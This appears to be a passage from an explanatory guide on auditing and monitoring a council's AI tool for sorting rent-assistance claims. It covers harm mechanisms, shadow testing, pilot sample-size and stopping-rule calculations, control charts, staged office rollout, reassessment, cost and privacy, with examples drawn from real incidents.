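Setting the limit beforehand fits the approach in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, where Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) treat auditing as the statistical problem of estimating how likely it is that a system has broken a stated limit, given noisy and incomplete data. In its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), Australia's federal Digital Transformation Agency similarly advises agencies to write acceptance criteria that are "specific, objective and verifiable".

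### Deciding what to measure

Wrongful delays are only one possible harm. To find others, the council can trace who the tool affects and how, using the six mechanisms of harm in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). Hoffmann, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, derived these mechanisms from more than 200 real incidents.

| Mechanism | How it could happen here | What the council records |
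|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A manager has the tool built to hold valid claims and save money | Who chose each setting, and why |
| Misuse | An officer uses the tool to hold up a neighbour's claim | Who opened or changed each claim |
| Attack | Fraudsters tamper with the tool so that it passes their claims | Random checks of "pay" claims |
| AI failure | The tool misreads joint tenancies | Wrongful delays, complaints and appeals, sorted by cause |
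| Failure of human oversight | Officers find fault with a claim because the tool marked it | Second opinions from officers who can't see the mark |
| Integration harm | The tool works, but the extra checks keep officers off the phones | Phone waits, new claims, evictions and charities' caseloads |

A real case from Arkansas shows why the council needs more than an accuracy score. An algorithm that allocated home care to disabled people miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of them. People kept complaining, but according to Hoffmann neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The council therefore sorts complaints by cause, and five with the same cause in a month lead to an inspection of the tool.

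In another case, voice recognition software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspected cheating. Human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the UK government cancelled visas as a result. An alert threshold on the share of flagged tests would have exposed the problem almost immediately.

In Chicago, a gunfire detection system sent police out about 70 times a day, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number. Checking whether the detector recognised gunshots would not have revealed this delay.

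The council can use the six mechanisms to prompt ideas, but not to judge which harm is most likely. AI failures played a part in 89 of 200 randomly chosen incidents, but the database relies on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that it may under-represent less spectacular cases such as integration harm.

The council should also ask the people affected. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes starting with the concerns of people outside the technical team and turning each into something observable. If a tenants' adviser fears that people will "give up", the council can count claimants who never answer a request for documents.

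Attendees at workshops held by Rao and colleagues warned of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easiest to find. The council's system records payments but not evictions, so the council asks the local court and three advice charities for monthly totals, starting six months before the launch to establish a baseline.

### Who watches, and who can stop it

| | Shadow test | Live pilot | Full use |
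|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | About four months | Until the council replaces or retires the tool |
| Claims the tool sorts for real | None | A random half | All but a random tenth |
| What the council records | The tool's mark, the officer's decision and the outcome | The same, plus complaints, appeals, phone waits and outside totals | The same, plus repeated delays to one household |
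| Who reads it | An analyst in the audit team, weekly | The analyst weekly; a panel with a tenants' representative at five set times | The analyst weekly, the panel monthly and an outside auditor yearly |
| What triggers a pause | Missing records or a data leak | Too many wrongful delays at a set time, over 30% of a day's claims held, or an eviction notice after a wrongful delay | A result outside the control limits, or any of the pilot's urgent triggers |
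| How the council undoes a mistake | It corrects any staff errors it finds | It reviews the claim within two working days and pays what it owes | The same, plus a search for everyone affected by the same fault |

The analyst can pause the tool without asking the manager who bought it. The NSW Government's 2022 framework similarly requires different people to be responsible for using the outputs, for the project's results, for technical performance and for data. It also calls for regular outside audits of high-risk systems.

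This plan works only if the organisation keeps track of its AI systems. A 2026 audit of technology governance at ten New South Wales agencies found that only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that the state's new policy requires each agency to appoint an accountable official.

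A claimant or an adviser can phone to ask for a review of a delayed claim, and an officer who wasn't involved in the original check carries it out. When the council finds a wrongful delay, it pays the claim at once, refunds any late fees, and writes to the landlord to explain the late rent. Money can't fully undo an eviction, so anyone who reports an eviction notice gets an emergency payment while the checks continue.

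### The shadow test and the claims nobody flagged

In a typical month of the shadow test, staff hold 240 claims and the tool would have held 260. The two groups have 180 claims in common. They differ on 140 claims, 80 that only the tool would have held and 60 that only staff held. Officers also check the tool's 80 after payment, so the council knows the outcome of every claim that staff or the tool picked out.

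Staff and the tool each wrongly flag 100 valid claims, but the tool finds 160 real problems and staff find 140. On these figures, the tool is as good as staff at avoiding wrongful delays and better at finding problems.

The council still doesn't know how many problems are among the 1,740 claims that the tool marks "pay". Each month an officer checks a random 100 of them. If two have problems, the best estimate for all 1,740 is 2%, or about 35 claims. The tool would then be catching 160 of about 195 problems, or 82%.

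One month's sample gives only a rough estimate, because two problems in 100 could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. After a year of checks, 24 problems in 1,200 would narrow the range to about 1.3–3%.

The officer must not choose which claims to check, because picking suspicious-looking ones would make the tool seem worse than it is. The checks take place after payment, so nobody waits longer for their money. Some will show that the council has paid a family too little, and the council then makes up the difference.

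### How many claims the pilot needs

In the live pilot, software randomly assigns half the households to the tool and half to staff. Claimants who object to the tool go to staff before the random assignment, so their choice doesn't distort the comparison. The officers who check held claims can't see whether the tool or a colleague flagged a claim. Otherwise the tool's flag could influence the recorded outcome, as a sepsis alarm can.

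Even if the tool were no worse than staff, the two halves would differ somewhat by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences. With n claims in each half and true rates p₁ and p₂, it is

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n}.

At the usual 5% significance level, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors. The council also wants 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real rise to 7% four times out of five. For this, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, so the number of claims needed in each half is

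7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200.

With 1,000 claims a month in each half, this takes just over two months. If the tool does raise the rate to 7%, about 44 more households will suffer a wrongful delay during that time. Smaller effects take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would need about 8,100 claims in each half, which would take eight months.

Changes in small groups take much longer to detect. If a tenth of claimants are disabled, each half of the pilot includes only 100 of them a month, and the council would need about 22 months to detect a rise from 5% to 7% among them. In under three months, it could reliably detect only a much larger rise, to nearly 12%.

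The council could run the pilot for longer, but a harmful tool would then hurt more people. It would be better to have someone read every case in which the council wrongly delayed a disabled person's claim. At 5% there would be only about ten a month across both halves, and a shared cause might be obvious from the files. The council must also decide what counts as equal treatment before it compares groups, since Amsterdam's fairness measures gave conflicting results.

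### Checking the results early

The council doesn't want to wait two months to discover a serious problem, so it plans to compare the two halves five times, at equal intervals. But each comparison is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the tool makes no difference and the council applies the 5% level every time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. It would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if each comparison used a separate set of claims, but each one includes all the earlier claims, so the results tend to agree.

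The Pocock correction, a standard method, uses the same stricter significance level for every comparison. With five comparisons, a level of about 1.6% brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. The gap must then be at least 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. To keep 80% power, the council needs about 23% more claims, for a total of 2,700 in each half. Collecting them takes nearly three months, and the last checks take another month to finish.

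The table shows the council's stopping rule if staff wrongly delay exactly 5% of claims throughout.

| Claims so far in each half | Wrongful delays by staff | Wrongful delays by the tool that trigger a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 540 | 27 | 48 (8.9%) |
| 1,080 | 54 | 82 (7.6%) |
| 1,620 | 81 | 114 (7.0%) |
| 2,160 | 108 | 146 (6.8%) |
| 2,700 | 135 | 177 (6.6%) |

At first only a large excess stops the pilot, because small samples vary more. The urgent triggers don't depend on these comparisons. For example, if the tool holds over 30% of a day's claims, the analyst switches it off that day and staff take over the sorting.

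The tool may still cause harm even if the pilot finishes without a pause. If the wrongful delay rate is 5% in both halves, the results are still compatible with a rise of up to about 1.4 percentage points, or 28 extra wrongful delays a month in full use. This is below the council's limit, so the council can go ahead. Evictions are harder to rule out because, by the rule of three, even 2,700 claims without an eviction are compatible with a rate of one in 900, or about 27 evictions a year in full use.

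### Introducing the tool office by office

A random split of claims can miss harm that affects both halves equally. If the tool's marks create more work, officers may answer the phone more slowly for everyone, and the comparison would show no difference. To detect such effects, the council returns all eight offices to staff sorting after the pilot. It then introduces the tool in two randomly chosen offices every two months until all eight have it.

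Offices still waiting for the tool serve as a comparison group for those that have it. The order in which offices get the tool must be random because the managers who volunteer to go first may run the best offices.

This design is weak for measuring wrongful delays. Claims from one office tend to have similar outcomes because the same officers handle them, so each extra claim adds less information. If differences between offices account for a share ρ of the total variation, and each office supplies m claims, then n claims are worth only

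n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose ρ is just 0.01. Four offices can then never be worth more than 4 ÷ 0.01 = 400 independent claims, however many they handle, and the council needs at least 2,200. Comparing each office with its own earlier results helps, because it removes lasting differences between offices. But the staged introduction can't replace the random split. It is better suited to measures that belong to a whole office, such as phone waits or the number of new claims.

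### Control charts

In full use, the tool sorts 1,800 claims a month and staff sort a random 200. The analyst plots the tool's wrongful delays on a control chart, a graph with a centre line at the normal rate and limits three standard errors above and below it. Here one standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,800) ≈ 0.5 percentage points,

so the limits are about 3.5% and 6.5%, or 63 and 117 claims. If nothing has changed, only about one month in 370 will fall outside them. The analyst should investigate a result below the lower limit too, because it may mean that officers have stopped recording delays properly.

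If the true rate rises to 7%, there is a 78% chance that the chart will show it in the first month. The council can't tell from the chart whether the rise was caused by the tool or by something else, such as a confusing new form. To find out, the analyst compares the tool's claims with the 200 sorted by staff. With so few staff-sorted claims, this comparison takes more than five months to detect a rise from 5% to 7% reliably.

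A slow rise can stay inside the limits for a long time. The panel therefore also investigates if eight months in a row are above the centre line, which would happen by chance in only one of every 256 eight-month periods. The centre line has to stay at 5%, because if the council reset it to the latest average every year, a slow rise would come to look normal.

Targets can also distort the figures. Attendees at Rao and colleagues' workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If managers judge officers by wrongful delays, some officers may record valid claims as "incomplete", which the second opinions would reveal.

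### Weekly, monthly or when something changes

The NSW Government's 2022 framework recommends weekly monitoring and calibration for operational systems that keep training and have moderate remaining risk, and monthly for low-risk ones. High-risk systems need their own schedule, and the council's tool would probably count as high-risk because it recommends decisions that can harm people. The government's description of the 2026 replacement, NSW Government guidance for public servants, gives no intervals.

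Rao and colleagues list as open questions what the right interval is and whether time or events should determine it. One workshop attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The Digital Transformation Agency has agencies propose their own intervals and suggests revising the monitoring plan after events such as upgrades, error reports or changes in input data.

Judging by the council's numbers, the monitoring interval should depend on the size of the fault the council wants to catch, as well as on risk. A weekly chart covers about 415 claims, so its upper limit is 8.2%. If the true rate rises to 7%, the chance of crossing that limit is only 17% in any one week and about 52% over four weeks, compared with 78% for one monthly chart. But if a software fault pushes the rate to 15%, the weekly chart will almost certainly show it as soon as that week's outcomes are known. The council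 should use both charts and check daily how many claims the tool holds, which it can count without waiting for outcomes.

New South Wales's intervals are a sensible minimum for an agency that has no plan. But for a service with only 50 claims a month, a weekly error rate would be mostly noise, and reading every case would be more useful.

### Following people after the pilot

A year after the pilot, the council compares rent arrears and evictions between the two original halves, even though the tool now sorts most claims from both. If 10% of the staff half are in arrears, the council needs to trace about 1,770 people in each half to detect a rate of 13% in the other. It started with about 2,700 in each, so it could lose track of a third and still detect that difference. But the result would be misleading if most of the people it lost had been evicted.

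The council also looks for cumulative harm by counting wrongful delays per household. Suppose 6,000 households each claim four times a year and every claim has an independent 5% chance of a wrongful delay. About three households would have three or more wrongful delays in a year. If the council finds 60, the tool is probably delaying the same households repeatedly, even if the monthly rate is still 5%. One remedy is to exempt a household from further checks for a year after a check finds no problems, unless its circumstances change.

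### Before the council changes how it uses the tool

Six months into full use, the fraud team asks for the tool's marks to decide whom to visit at home. The software would be the same, but a wrongly marked claimant would face a visit from an investigator instead of a three-week wait. In the shadow test, 100 of the 260 "check" marks (38%) were on valid claims. The earlier pilot therefore can't justify the new use, and the council should start again with a new assessment and a shadow test.

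Software updates need a quicker procedure. The council's contract requires the vendor to announce every change, which NEDA says Tessa's vendor failed to do. The analyst runs each new version on last month's 2,000 claims. If more than 20 marks change, the council repeats the shadow test before installing the update.

The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to revise their assessments when data sources, functions or user groups change. An older system can still escape reassessment. iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reports that reassessment was not mandatory for Revenue NSW's AI tools. The council also sets a yearly date for reassessment, so that it doesn't depend on someone noticing a change.

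### Cost, privacy and the burden on claimants

The monitoring would take about 100 staff hours a month.

| Task | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| 100 random checks, at 30 minutes each | 50 |
| 40 second opinions, at 30 minutes each | 20 |
| Reading complaints and preparing figures | 20 |
| 60 phone calls to claimants, at 10 minutes each | 10 |

If the tool saves five minutes on each of 1,800 claims, it frees 150 hours. Monitoring takes two-thirds of that, so a business case that left it out would overstate the saving threefold. Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that some organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost. The council could halve the random checks after a good first year, which would save 25 hours but make the estimate of missed problems less precise. It should keep monitoring complaints and appeals, which costs little and can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure.

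Paperwork can cause delays too. One attendee described waiting months for approval of studies that were officially exempt from human-subjects review. The council should therefore arrange access to court and charity figures well before the shadow test.

Privacy limits how finely the council can break down its results. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details in a record may identify someone even without a name. The NSW Government's 2022 risk table rates sensitive data about an identifiable group of fewer than five people as very high risk, and data about a group of 20 to 50 as low risk. If the council published monthly counts of wrongful delays to disabled claimants for each office, most entries would describe only one or two people. A quarterly total for the whole city would cover about 27 people. The analyst can still examine individual files, with a record of who opened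 them, and the charities send only totals.

Monitoring also places some burden on claimants. Workshop attendees expected most people to ignore automatic surveys, leaving mainly unhappy users to answer. So the council instead phones 60 randomly chosen people a month, including some who abandoned their claims, and asks what went wrong and whether it affected anyone else. Nobody has to answer, and the caller doesn't work in the team that decides claims.
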